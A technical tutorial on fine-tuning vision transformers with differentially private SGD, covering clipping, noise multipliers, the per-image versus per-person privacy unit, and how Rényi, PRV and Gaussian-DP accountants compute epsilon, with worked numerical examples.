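# Noise, clipping and privacy budget when fine-tuning vision transformers with DP-SGD

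## How DP-SGD fine-tunes a vision transformer

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a neural network on sensitive data so that the finished network reveals very little about any single training record. Unlike ordinary training, it limits how far one record can push the network's parameters in one update and adds random noise to that update. This gives the network a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, whose strength is expressed by two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). DP-SGD also reduces accuracy, most of all on small datasets, because they have fewer records over which the noise can average out.

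Abadi, McMahan and colleagues introduced the usual form of DP-SGD in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). According to the practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), Song and colleagues had already added noise to the training of linear classifiers in 2013, where the size of each record's gradient has a known limit. Deep networks have no easily computed limit, so Abadi and colleagues imposed one by scaling down each record's gradient if its norm exceeded a chosen threshold.

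DP-SGD works far better for image classification when it starts from a network pretrained on public images. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports results at ε = 1 on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 56.8% when training started from random parameters and 94.7% when it started from a network pretrained on the public ImageNet collection. The usual approach is therefore to pretrain without privacy on public data, then fine-tune with DP-SGD on the private images. Fine-tuning without privacy is risky when there are few images, because attacks that test whether an image was in the training set succeed more often when each class has fewer images, as *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues,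 2024) reports.

### The pretrained network and what fine-tuning changes

A vision transformer (ViT) treats an image as a sequence of small square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, by then the standard architecture for text, to image patches instead of words. In ViT-B/16, "B" stands for the Base size and 16 is the side of a patch in pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch's 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values into a vector of 768 numbers. The network adds a code for the patch's position and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front. Twelve layers then process the 197 vectors. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between the vectors, and a small two-layer network transforms each vector separately. The class token's final 768 numbers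 are the features of the image, and a classifier turns them into one score per class.

Pretraining sets this network's roughly 86 million parameters, for instance on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in 21,000 classes. To fine-tune the network, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace the old classifier with a new linear one, the head, whose weights all start at zero. Everything before the head is the backbone. *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (Tobaben, Shysheya et al., 2023) compares training the head alone, training all parameters, and training the head together with the scale and offset parameters in the backbone's normalization layers. The last option is called FiLM.

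The running example is a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on a private collection of 5,000 images in 100 classes, with 50 images ("shots") per class and a target of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The new head has 768 × 100 = 76,800 weights, plus 100 offsets. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same experiment in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned a ViT-Base with FiLM on a tenth of CIFAR-100, which is also 5,000 images in 100 classes, at the same privacy budget. CIFAR-100 is public and only stands in for private data. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the 5,000 fine-tuning images and doesn't protect people whose pictures were in the pretraining set.

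### What epsilon and delta mean

A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Here M is the whole training run, including its random batches and noise, and its output is the trained model. Two datasets D and D′ are adjacent when they differ in one record. For any property the trained model might have, its probability when a given record is in the data is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability without the record, plus δ. The same bound holds with D and D′ swapped, so removing the record cannot raise the probability by more than that either.

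At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. Suppose a test examines a finished model and wrongly flags a certain photograph as a training image in 1% of the runs that did not use it. The test can then flag the photograph in at most about 2.7% of the runs that did use it, which makes it a poor test. At ε = 8, the factor is 2,981, and the same inequality allows a test with a 1% false alarm rate to flag the photograph in almost every run that used it. Training at ε = 8 may still protect the photograph well in practice, but the definition alone does not guarantee it.

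The bound holds even against the opponent Abadi and colleagues assume, who knows the training procedure, has the model's parameters, and may control all the other records.

δ is an allowance for rare outcomes that break the ε bound. *How to DP-fy ML* explains its size through a worst case. Imagine an algorithm that, for each record, has a probability δ of emitting something that could only appear if the record were present. With N records the expected number of exposed records is δN. In the running example that is 5,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.05. At δ = 1/N, here 2 × 10⁻⁴, it would be one whole record, which is why the guide wants δ well below 1/N. DP-SGD does not actually fail in this all-or-nothing manner. With Gaussian noise, every smaller δ simply comes with a somewhat larger ε. But it follows that an ε means little until one knows its δ. In their few-shot experiments Tobaben and colleagues set δ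 to 1/N, so "ε = 1" on 5,000 images in their setup is a weaker statement than "ε = 1" in the setup of Rehn and colleagues, who used 10⁻⁵ throughout.

*How to DP-fy ML* calls ε ≤ 1 a strong formal guarantee and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one. Above 10, it considers the formal guarantee too weak to count on its own as evidence that the data are anonymous. These thresholds are judgements informed by the values used in deployments and research papers, and they come with a condition about people.

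### One image or one person

"Differ in one record" leaves two things open: what may happen to the record, and what a record is.

The usual rule is add/remove adjacency, in which one dataset has the record and the other lacks it. Abadi and colleagues use it with an image and its label as the record, so the label is protected as much as the image. A variant swaps the record for an empty one and gives guarantees with nearly the same meaning. Under replace-one adjacency, an arbitrary different record replaces the old one, which amounts to one removal and one addition. A guarantee at a given ε is then about twice as strong, so ε = 1 under add/remove is roughly comparable to ε = 2 under replace-one. Comparing two published results therefore requires knowing which rule each used. The running example uses add/remove.

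What a record is matters more. If it is one image, the guarantee hides whether any one image was in the data. A patient with five scans in the collection has five records there, and hiding each scan separately is not the same as hiding the patient. The condition in *How to DP-fy ML* is exactly this: its tiers apply when the unit of protection is a person, or when it is an example and each person contributes at most one. The guide also gives a conversion. If a training run is (ε, δ)-private for single examples, it is

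$$\left(k\varepsilon,\; k\,e^{k\varepsilon}\,\delta\right)\text{-private}$$

for any group of k examples. The running example degrades quickly under this formula:

| Images per person (k) | ε for the person | δ for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00015 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0074 |
| 10 | 10 | above 1, so no guarantee |

If 1,000 people gave five images each, the worst-case reading of δ would allow about seven of them to be exposed. The formula is general and may well be pessimistic for DP-SGD, but reporting the per-image ε as a per-person guarantee would still be misleading.

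*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) likewise points out that, with text, people who contribute more records get weaker protection. It evaluates two remedies. The first applies a group conversion like the one above, which is tolerable only when k is small. The second changes DP-SGD to limit each person's total influence directly. The effective dataset then shrinks from 5,000 images to 1,000 people, which lowers accuracy. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats bounding each user's contribution as part of preparing the data, before training starts.

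A single photograph can also show several people. *It's My Data Too* (2025) studies training examples that belong to more than one person. In its stronger definition, two datasets are adjacent when all the examples involving one person may differ arbitrarily and all other examples stay the same, so a group photograph counts towards everyone in it. For most small image collections, it is probably simpler to keep one image per person if the data allow it, and otherwise to state the cap on images per person.

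### One step of DP-SGD

The loss measures how wrong the model is on an image. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per trainable parameter, and it gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients of a random batch of images and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

A single image's gradient can reveal a lot about the image. In the running example, the head starts at all zeros, so every class gets probability 1/100 at the first step. For the head weights, the gradient of one image then consists of 100 copies of the image's feature vector, one per class. The copy for the correct class is multiplied by −0.99 and the other 99 by 0.01, so anyone who saw the gradient could read off both the label and the features. DP-SGD therefore never updates the model with a raw gradient. One step works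 as follows.

1. Draw the batch. Every image enters independently with probability q, so the batch size varies around its expected value B = qN. With N = 5,000 and q = 0.1, B is 500, and a typical batch falls within twenty or so of that.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each image in the batch separately. Standard software is fastest when it computes only the batch's total, and this is the slowest part of DP-SGD.
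3. Clip. If the length of $g_i$ exceeds the clipping threshold C, shrink the whole vector until its length is C. Leave shorter gradients alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add noise to the sum: an independent Gaussian number for every trainable parameter, with standard deviation σC. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the expected batch size B. The actual size will not do, because it depends on which images are in the dataset.
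7. Multiply by the learning rate η and subtract the result from the parameters.

As one formula, with $\xi$ a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\sigma C\,\xi\right).$$

DP-SGD must add the noise in item 5 to every trainable parameter, even those whose gradient is zero, or the privacy guarantee fails. In the running example, the head starts at all zeros and passes no gradient back to the backbone, so under FiLM the first update to the normalization scales and offsets is pure noise. Frozen parameters need no noise because they are not updated.

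Now a case small enough to do by hand: a model with two parameters, three images in the batch, and C = 2.

| Gradient | Length | Multiplied by | After clipping | After clipping, divided by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.4 | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | (0.3, −0.4) | (0.15, −0.2) |
| (0, −2.5) | 2.5 | 0.8 | (0, −2) | (0, −1) |
| Sum | | | (1.5, −0.8) | (0.75, −0.4) |

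If σ is 0.5, the noise has standard deviation 0.5 × 2 = 1 in each coordinate. Suppose the sampled noise is (0.5, −0.4), which makes the noisy sum (2.0, −1.2). If the dataset has 40 images and q is 0.1, the expected batch size is 4. DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by 4, even though this batch has three images, which gives (0.5, −0.3). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change by (−0.05, +0.03).

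Clipping ensures that removing any one image changes the sum by at most C. Removing the first image, for example, changes the clipped sum from (1.5, −0.8) to (0.3, −2.4), a change of length 2, which is C. Without clipping, removing the same image would have changed the sum by 5, and removing another might have changed it by 500, so no fixed amount of noise would have been enough.

Clipping also determines the unit of protection, because it limits how much each unit can contribute to an update. Operations within one unit before clipping use no extra privacy budget. De and colleagues therefore average the gradients of several augmented copies of an image (random crops and mirror images) and then clip the average. If they clipped each copy separately, one image could contribute several times. To protect people instead of images, the algorithm samples people, combines the gradients from each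 person's pictures, and clips the combined gradient.

### Dividing by the clipping threshold

In the standard form above, C affects the size of the update. Halve C when most gradients exceed it, and the step roughly halves too, so the learning rate needs retuning every time C changes. De and colleagues avoid this by dividing each gradient by C after clipping it:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta_{\text{norm}}}{B}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} g_i\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{C},\frac{1}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\sigma\,\xi\right).$$

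Every image now contributes a vector of length at most 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Rehn and colleagues state that the two forms give identical updates when $\eta_{\text{norm}} = C\,\eta_{\text{std}}$, as the last column of the table shows. The sum is (0.75, −0.4), and the same random draw, scaled by σ alone, is (0.25, −0.2). Adding them gives (1.0, −0.6), and dividing by 4 gives (0.25, −0.15). The matching learning rate is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the parameters again move by (−0.05, +0.03).

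De and colleagues point out that the order of operations is critical. Suppose C = 2 and a programmer divides by C before clipping to C. The gradient (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, and clipping reduces it to length 2. But the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is calibrated for contributions of length 1. The real noise multiplier is therefore 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the ε that the software prints is wrong, and the training curve would not reveal the mistake.

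The rescaling rule applies to plain gradient descent. Many people instead pass the clipped, noisy gradient to the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor such as C cancels almost entirely, and the learning rate can stay the same when C changes. The privacy guarantee is the same with either optimizer because the noise is added before Adam uses the gradient.

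### Why C does not change epsilon

For a fixed noise multiplier σ, the clipping norm C does not affect the privacy guarantee. Adding or removing one image shifts the clipped sum by at most C, and the added noise has standard deviation σC. Dividing both by C gives a shift of at most 1 and noise of standard deviation σ. Because C is a known constant, this rescaling reveals nothing new about the data. A larger C raises the limit on each image's contribution and the noise in the same proportion.

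What remains is σ, the sampling rate q, and the number of steps T. The sampling rate matters because an image that probably was not in the batch is harder to detect, and T matters because every step releases a little more information. Abadi and colleagues prove that, for ε below a certain limit, the run is (ε, δ)-private if

$$\sigma\;\ge\; c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

for some constant c. The clipping threshold appears nowhere in it, and neither does the number of parameters. In practice nobody sets σ from this formula, whose constant is unspecified; a program known as an accountant computes ε numerically from σ, q and T at the chosen δ. The result also covers more than the final model. De and colleagues note that the accounting adds up the cost of every step, so all the intermediate models could be published under the same budget, and averaging them costs no extra privacy.

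All this assumes that σ is the noise multiplier and that C was chosen without using the private images. Some papers instead report the standard deviation of the noise, which already includes the factor C, and *How to DP-fy ML* warns against entering that number into a privacy accountant. Trying ten thresholds on the private images and keeping the best is a further use of the data, which the ε of the final run does not account for.

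The choice of C strongly affects accuracy. The three gradients in the earlier example have a true sum of (3.3, 1.1). With C = 20, nothing is clipped and the sum is correct, but the noise has a standard deviation of 10 per coordinate, which is much larger than the sum. With C = 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, small enough to make out the clipped sum of (0.24, −0.20), but the second coordinate has the wrong sign. This happens because clipping cuts all three gradients to the same length, so the large one no longer outweighs the others. A privacy accountant returns the same ε for both settings.

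### Batch normalization and layer normalization

One image can shift the sum by at most C only if it affects no gradient but its own. Batch normalization, used in many older vision networks, violates this condition. During training, a batch normalization layer computes the mean and variance of its inputs over the whole batch and uses them to rescale every image's values. Removing one image from a batch of 500 therefore changes the gradients of the other 499. Each of those is still clipped to length at most C, but it can change by as much as 2C, so the sum can move much further than the noise was meant to hide. The layer also keeps running averages of the mean and variance for later use, and these go into the finished model with no noise added. Opacus, the main DP-SGD library for the PyTorch framework, does not allow training of networks that contain such layers.

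To avoid the problem, one can compute the batch statistics on public images, or add noise to them and account for the extra privacy loss. The common solution for convolutional networks is group normalization, which computes its statistics within a single image. De and colleagues trained a 40-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. It reached 50.8% validation accuracy with batch normalization removed and 66.3% with group normalization in its place.

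Vision transformers avoid the difficulty because they use layer normalization, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues place before every attention step and every two-layer network. The layer computes a separate mean and variance for each of an image's 197 vectors, using only that vector's 768 numbers. Each gradient therefore still depends on only one image, and the bound of C holds. The layer then applies a learned scale and offset, which FiLM trains. DP-SGD treats their gradients and those of the head as one vector when it clips and adds noise.

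## Computing epsilon from the noise multiplier, sampling rate and steps

Commonly used accountants return different values of ε for the same σ, q, T and δ. For one run worked out below, the values range from 1.00 to 1.32. The choice of accountant does not change how much the trained model leaks, but a looser accountant gives a weaker guarantee, so a run calibrated with it needs more noise to meet the same target.

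### The privacy loss

Suppose D contains a particular image, D′ is the same dataset without it, and someone observes an output o of the training run. The privacy loss at o is

$$L(o)=\log\frac{\Pr[M(D)=o]}{\Pr[M(D')=o]},$$

with a natural logarithm, and with probability densities where outputs are continuous. An output that is e times as likely with the image as without it has a loss of 1. An output that is equally likely either way has a loss of 0, and one that is likelier without the image has a negative loss. Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, describe the loss as the actual ε of a specific output. Since the training noise is random, the output is random, and so is L.

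If L never exceeded ε, the run would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a few outputs always exceed any given ε, and δ has to cover them. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, give the exact relation:

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-e^{\varepsilon-L})\big]=\Pr_{D}[L>\varepsilon]-e^{\varepsilon}\Pr_{D'}[L>\varepsilon].$$

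The expectation is over outputs of training on D. An output whose loss is barely above ε adds almost nothing to δ, while one with a very large loss adds nearly its whole probability. Each run has a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and "ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵" is one point on it. The definition must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so an accountant computes ε in both directions and keeps the larger value.

### Why losses add over steps

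A DP-SGD run releases T noisy updates. The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the first update, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The ratio in the definition of L is then a product of T ratios, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$L=L_1+L_2+\dots+L_T.$$

The gradients at step 50 depend on the parameters, which depend on the 49 earlier updates, so the distribution of L₅₀ seems to depend on how training has gone. Zhu, Dong and Wang (2022), in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function*, handle this with a dominating pair, which is two fixed distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs of a step on any two adjacent datasets. They prove that dominating pairs for the single steps combine into a dominating pair for the whole run. In DP-SGD the same pair works for every step, so an accountant can treat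 the T losses as independent draws from one distribution, regardless of the images or the current parameters.

When every image is in every batch, the worst case is an image whose clipped gradient has the full length C. Adding that image shifts the sum by 1/σ, measured in units of the noise's standard deviation, so the pair consists of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, one centred at 1/σ and the other at 0.

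### A full-batch run by hand

This full-batch case, q = 1, is the one where the exact answer has a formula. The loss of one step is normally distributed with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². Means and variances of independent normal variables add, so after T steps

$$L\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{\mu^2}{2},\,\mu^2\right),\qquad \mu=\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}.$$

A single Gaussian step with noise multiplier σ/√T would have the same loss. A hundred steps at σ = 37.3 thus leak exactly as much as one step at σ = 3.73. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the curve is

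$$\delta=\Phi(\mu/2-\varepsilon/\mu)\;-\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-\mu/2-\varepsilon/\mu).$$

For the running example's target of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, solving this numerically gives μ ≈ 0.268. A run of 100 steps then needs σ = 10/0.268, or about 37.3. As a check, μ = 0.2681 gives ε/μ = 3.730 and μ/2 = 0.134. The first term is then Φ(−3.596) = 0.0001616, and the second is 2.718 × Φ(−3.864) = 2.718 × 0.0000558 = 0.0001516. Their difference is 0.0000100, which matches the target δ.

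The first term, the probability that the loss exceeds 1, is sixteen times larger than δ. Most outputs whose loss exceeds 1 do so only slightly.

Adding up the ε of each step would give a much looser bound. Each step alone has an ε of about 0.111 at δ = 10⁻⁷. The simplest composition rule adds the ε values and the δ values, which gives ε ≈ 11 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a run whose true ε is 1.00. The rule assumes that every step produces a bad outcome for the same image, but the privacy losses are positive at some steps and negative at others, so they largely cancel. Their total has a mean of only 0.036, and its standard deviation of 0.268 has grown with √T instead of T.

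### The moments accountant and Rényi DP

With small batches, the distribution of the total loss has no such formula. The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues introduced together with DP-SGD, avoids computing it. For a range of positive numbers λ, it computes the log moment of the loss of one step,

$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda L_1}\big].$$

These log moments add over steps, so the accountant multiplies by T. It then bounds δ by Markov's inequality, trying many values of λ and keeping the best:

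$$\delta\;\le\;\min_{\lambda}\,\exp\!\big(T\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda L_1}]-\lambda\varepsilon\big).$$

In an example from Abadi and colleagues with q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier general theorem, which uses only the (ε, δ) of each step, gives 9.34.

Mironov's Rényi differential privacy (2017) restates the same idea in standard notation and has largely replaced the original. The Rényi divergence of order α between the two output distributions is the log moment at λ = α − 1, divided by α − 1. Writing $D_\alpha$ for the total over all steps, the textbook conversion is

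$$\varepsilon=D_\alpha+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1},$$

minimized over α. It is the Markov bound above, solved for ε.

In the full-batch run, $D_\alpha$ is αμ²/2, or 0.0359α. The best order α is about 18.9, where the two terms are 0.679 and 0.643. They sum to an ε bound of 1.32, compared with the run's exact ε of 1.00.

Much of that gap is easy to remove. The textbook conversion replaces the quantity $\max(0,1-e^{\varepsilon-L})$ inside the expectation by the larger quantity $e^{\lambda(L-\varepsilon)}$. These two never touch. At its closest, the first is still smaller than the second by a factor of $\frac{1}{\alpha}(1-\frac{1}{\alpha})^{\alpha-1}$, and a better conversion includes this factor:

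$$\varepsilon=D_\alpha+\log\!\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right)-\frac{\log(\delta\alpha)}{\alpha-1}.$$

*Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) takes this version from work by Balle and colleagues. For the full-batch run, the best order is about 16.5. The factor there is 0.023, which makes the bound on δ at a given ε about 43 times smaller. The three terms are 0.593, −0.063 and 0.562, which add up to ε ≈ 1.09.

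| Method, full batch, 100 steps, δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε it returns at σ = 37.3 | σ it demands for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi, textbook conversion | 1.32 | 49.0 |
| Rényi, improved conversion | 1.09 | 40.5 |
| Exact formula | 1.00 | 37.3 |

Someone who calibrates with the textbook conversion adds 31% more noise than the guarantee requires. With the improved conversion the excess is about 8%.

No formula that converts a Rényi bound to ε can remove all of the remaining gap, as Zhu and colleagues show with two mechanisms. One adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1. The other is randomized response, which reports a yes-or-no answer truthfully with probability 0.73 and flips it otherwise. Both satisfy the same Rényi bound, α/2 at every order α. At δ = 0.3, the Gaussian mechanism has ε = 0.277 and randomized response has ε = 0.471. A formula that uses only the Rényi bound gives both mechanisms the same ε, which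 must be at least 0.471 to be valid for randomized response.

Any error in Rényi accounting therefore makes ε too large, not too small, and the computation time does not grow with T. With Poisson subsampling and add/remove adjacency, as in the running example, it is never tighter than an exact method. Bok found that it can be tighter than the methods usually called lossless when batches have a fixed size and adjacency is replace-one. In that setting, those methods need one dominating pair that works for every ε at once, which gives a rather loose bound. A Rényi accountant can use a different pair for each order, and in Bok's comparisons it often gave a smaller ε, particularly for long runs.

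### How subsampling lowers epsilon

Under Poisson subsampling an image enters each batch only with probability q. When it stays out, the update has the same distribution as it would without the image in the dataset. Let ℓ be the loss that an update would have had if the image had been certain to take part. The ratio of probabilities is then a weighted average of $e^{\ell}$ and 1, and the loss becomes, as Gopi and colleagues write it,

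$$L_1=\log\!\big(1+q\,(e^{\ell}-1)\big).$$

With q = 0.1, subsampling reduces a loss of 0.1 to 0.0105, about a tenth of its original value, and a loss of 1 to 0.159. But it only reduces a loss of 5 to 2.76, because for large ℓ the formula is close to ℓ − log(1/q), so subsampling just subtracts a constant. Subsampling is very effective when σ is large enough to keep the loss of each step small, and much less effective when σ is well below 1.

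In the running example, an expected batch of 500 images gives q = 0.1. At σ = 3.8, the privacy loss of a step has a standard deviation of about 0.263 before subsampling and 0.027 after it. A full-batch step at σ = 37.3 also has a standard deviation of 0.027, so over 100 steps the two runs should have nearly the same ε, even though the subsampled run's noise multiplier is about ten times smaller. DP-SGD divides the noise by the batch size, which is also ten times smaller, so the smaller multiplier does not give a tenfold gain in accuracy.

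The Rényi divergence of a subsampled step still has a formula when α is a whole number. Raising $1-q+q\,e^{\ell}$ to the power α and expanding gives

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_{k=0}^{\alpha}\binom{\alpha}{k}(1-q)^{\alpha-k}q^{k}\,e^{k(k-1)/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

At α = 15 this is 0.00589 per step, or 0.589 over the run, which the improved conversion turns into ε ≈ 1.15. The textbook conversion gives 1.40 at its best order. Both figures are a little higher than in the full-batch run because the logarithm reduces large losses less than small ones, which gives the total a heavier upper tail.

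### The Gaussian-DP approximation

The total loss is a sum of many independent terms, so the central limit theorem suggests that it is close to normal. If it were exactly normal, the full-batch formula would apply with a suitable μ. To find it, note that for small q the loss of a step is roughly $q(e^{\ell}-1)$, whose variance is $q^2(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)$ when the image is absent. Adding this up over T steps gives

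$$\mu\approx q\sqrt{T\,\big(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\big)}.$$

van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, reach the same limit for a scheme that assigns each image to one batch per epoch, where an epoch is one pass through the data.

A run has μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if telling whether a given image was in the data is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a standard normal distribution or from the same distribution shifted by μ. This guarantee is rigorous if it has been proved for that run, but the formula above gives only an approximation to μ that is valid in the limit of many steps.

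The formula is useful for planning because it simplifies to μ ≈ q√T/σ for large σ, so four times as many steps require twice the noise multiplier to keep μ the same. The simplified value is 6% too low at σ = 2 and 24% too low at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a μ more than three times larger. For the example from Abadi and colleagues (q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps), the full formula gives μ = 0.254 and ε ≈ 0.94, while their moments accountant gives ε = 1.26.

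Gopi and colleagues compared accountants on a run with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. The Gaussian-DP accountant significantly understated ε, which makes training look more private than it is, while the Rényi accountant significantly overstated it. A normal approximation fits poorly here because a given image enters only one batch per 1,000 steps on average. Its total privacy loss over those steps comes from one or two large jumps, or from none, so it is far from normally distributed. In addition, δ depends on the extreme upper tail, where the central limit theorem is least accurate.

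The approximation is more accurate in the running example, but it still underestimates ε and so overstates the privacy protection. At q = 0.1, σ = 3.8 and 100 steps, it gives μ = 0.268 and therefore ε = 1.00. The saddle-point method of Alghamdi and colleagues (2023), a sharper approximation, gives an estimate of about 1.04. In the full-batch case, this method reproduces the exact value of 1.00.

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, 100 steps | q = 1, σ = 37.3 | q = 0.1, σ = 3.8 |
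|---|---|---|
| Rényi, textbook conversion | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| Rényi, improved conversion | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Gaussian-DP approximation | 1.00 (exact here) | 1.00 |
| True value | 1.00 | about 1.04 |

If the true ε were 4% above the stated value, the statement "this run is (1, 10⁻⁵)-private" would be false, although the excess would hardly harm anybody. The formula should not be the basis of a published guarantee, because it does not indicate how large the error is.

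### Numerical accountants

The remaining option is to directly compute the privacy loss distribution (PLD), which is the distribution of the total loss. Gopi and colleagues call their version of this method the PRV accountant, after "privacy loss random variable".

1. Write down the distribution of the loss of one step, which for the subsampled Gaussian has a closed form in σ and q.
2. Cut off the extreme tails and round the loss to a grid of evenly spaced values.
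3. Compute the distribution of the sum of T such losses. Adding independent variables means convolving their distributions, and a fast Fourier transform turns T convolutions into one multiplication per frequency.
4. Read δ(ε) off the result with the exact relation given at the start.

Rounding introduces an error at every step, and the total could become large over thousands of steps. Gopi and colleagues shift the rounded losses so that their mean equals the true mean. The errors then tend to cancel, and the total error grows with √T instead of T. This allows a much coarser grid than in earlier work by Koskela and colleagues, whose implementation became unstable beyond 2,000 steps in one comparison. For the running example, an error of at most 0.01 in ε requires a grid of about 23,000 points, which is trivial to compute.

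The PRV accountant also returns an upper and a lower bound on ε, and on the test run with q = 0.001 the two were nearly equal. The upper bound is the one to report. The accountant's tolerance is adjustable and worth checking. Gopi and colleagues used 0.1 in that comparison, which would be a tenth of the budget at ε = 1. They also refuse values of δ below 10⁻¹⁰, where rounding errors start to dominate.

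Other PLD accountants round in a chosen direction to get a safe answer. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) explains that pessimistic rounding overestimates δ at every ε and so gives a valid guarantee, while optimistic rounding underestimates δ. The paper reports the pessimistic value and uses the optimistic one to measure how much of the reported ε comes from the grid alone.

These methods need only the distribution of one step's privacy loss, so they also work for noise that is not Gaussian. Rinberg and colleagues extended the PRV accountant to a family of noise distributions that includes the Gaussian and the more sharply peaked Laplace. In their DP-SGD experiments, Gaussian noise did at least as well as every other member of the family they could test.

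Bok names Opacus and JAX-Privacy as libraries that offer both Rényi and lossless accounting. For a run like the running example, a numerical accountant's upper bound is the best choice, and a Rényi accountant is a useful check. With the same inputs, the Rényi accountant should return a somewhat larger value, by roughly a tenth in the cases above. If its value is smaller, or several times larger, the two programs probably received different inputs.

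### Finding the noise multiplier for a target

In practice, the target ε and δ are usually fixed, along with q and T, and the software has to find σ. Accountants have no formula for this, but ε always falls as σ rises, so the software can use bisection. It starts with one σ that is too small and one that is large enough, tests the midpoint, keeps the half where ε crosses the target, and repeats until the interval is narrow. It must return the upper end of the last interval, where ε is at or below the target.

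In the running example, with q = 0.1 and 100 steps, σ = 3.80 gives ε ≈ 1.04, which is above the target, and σ = 3.96 gives 0.99. The search returns σ of about 3.94. The Gaussian-DP formula would have given 3.80, and a Rényi accountant would have given a value above 3.94.

Wrong inputs can cause larger errors than the choice of accountant. T is the number of steps. At q = 0.1 an epoch takes ten steps, so T is 100 for a 10-epoch run, and entering 10 instead would give a σ about three times too small. N is the number of images that can enter a batch. If 1,500 of the 5,000 images are set aside for validation, an expected batch of 500 means q = 500/3,500 = 0.143, and the σ found for 0.1 is too small. The accountant also assumes Poisson subsampling, but a data loader that shuffles the images does not do this. The computed ε covers one training run and leaves out the privacy loss from earlier runs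 used to choose the settings.

A tighter accountant can also allow longer training. Gopi and colleagues point out that lowering the computed ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many epochs within the same privacy budget. By the same scaling, replacing a textbook Rényi conversion with an exact method in the full-batch example would allow about 170 steps instead of 100 at σ = 49.

### Choosing delta

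With δ = 1/N, the few-shot runs of Tobaben and colleagues have a different δ for each dataset size. To make them comparable, the authors recomputed every ε at a fixed δ of 10⁻⁵, once with the Rényi accountant in Opacus, which they had used for calibration, and once with the PRV accountant. Some of the results:

| Training set | Images | Original δ | Stated ε | Rényi, δ = 10⁻⁵ | PRV, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
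| CIFAR-10, 1 shot | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.30–3.32 | 3.05–3.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 shot | 10 | 0.1 | 8 | 15.80–15.82 | 14.80–14.81 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 shot | 100 | 0.01 | 8 | 12.26–12.74 | 11.43–11.74 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 shots | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 1 | 1.22–1.23 | 1.13–1.14 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 shots | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 8 | 9.28–9.39 | 8.63–8.66 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 shots | 50,000 | 0.00002 | 1 | 1.03–1.04 | 0.96 |

Each entry is a range because runs with the same original ε used different σ, q and T, and their curves differ slightly.

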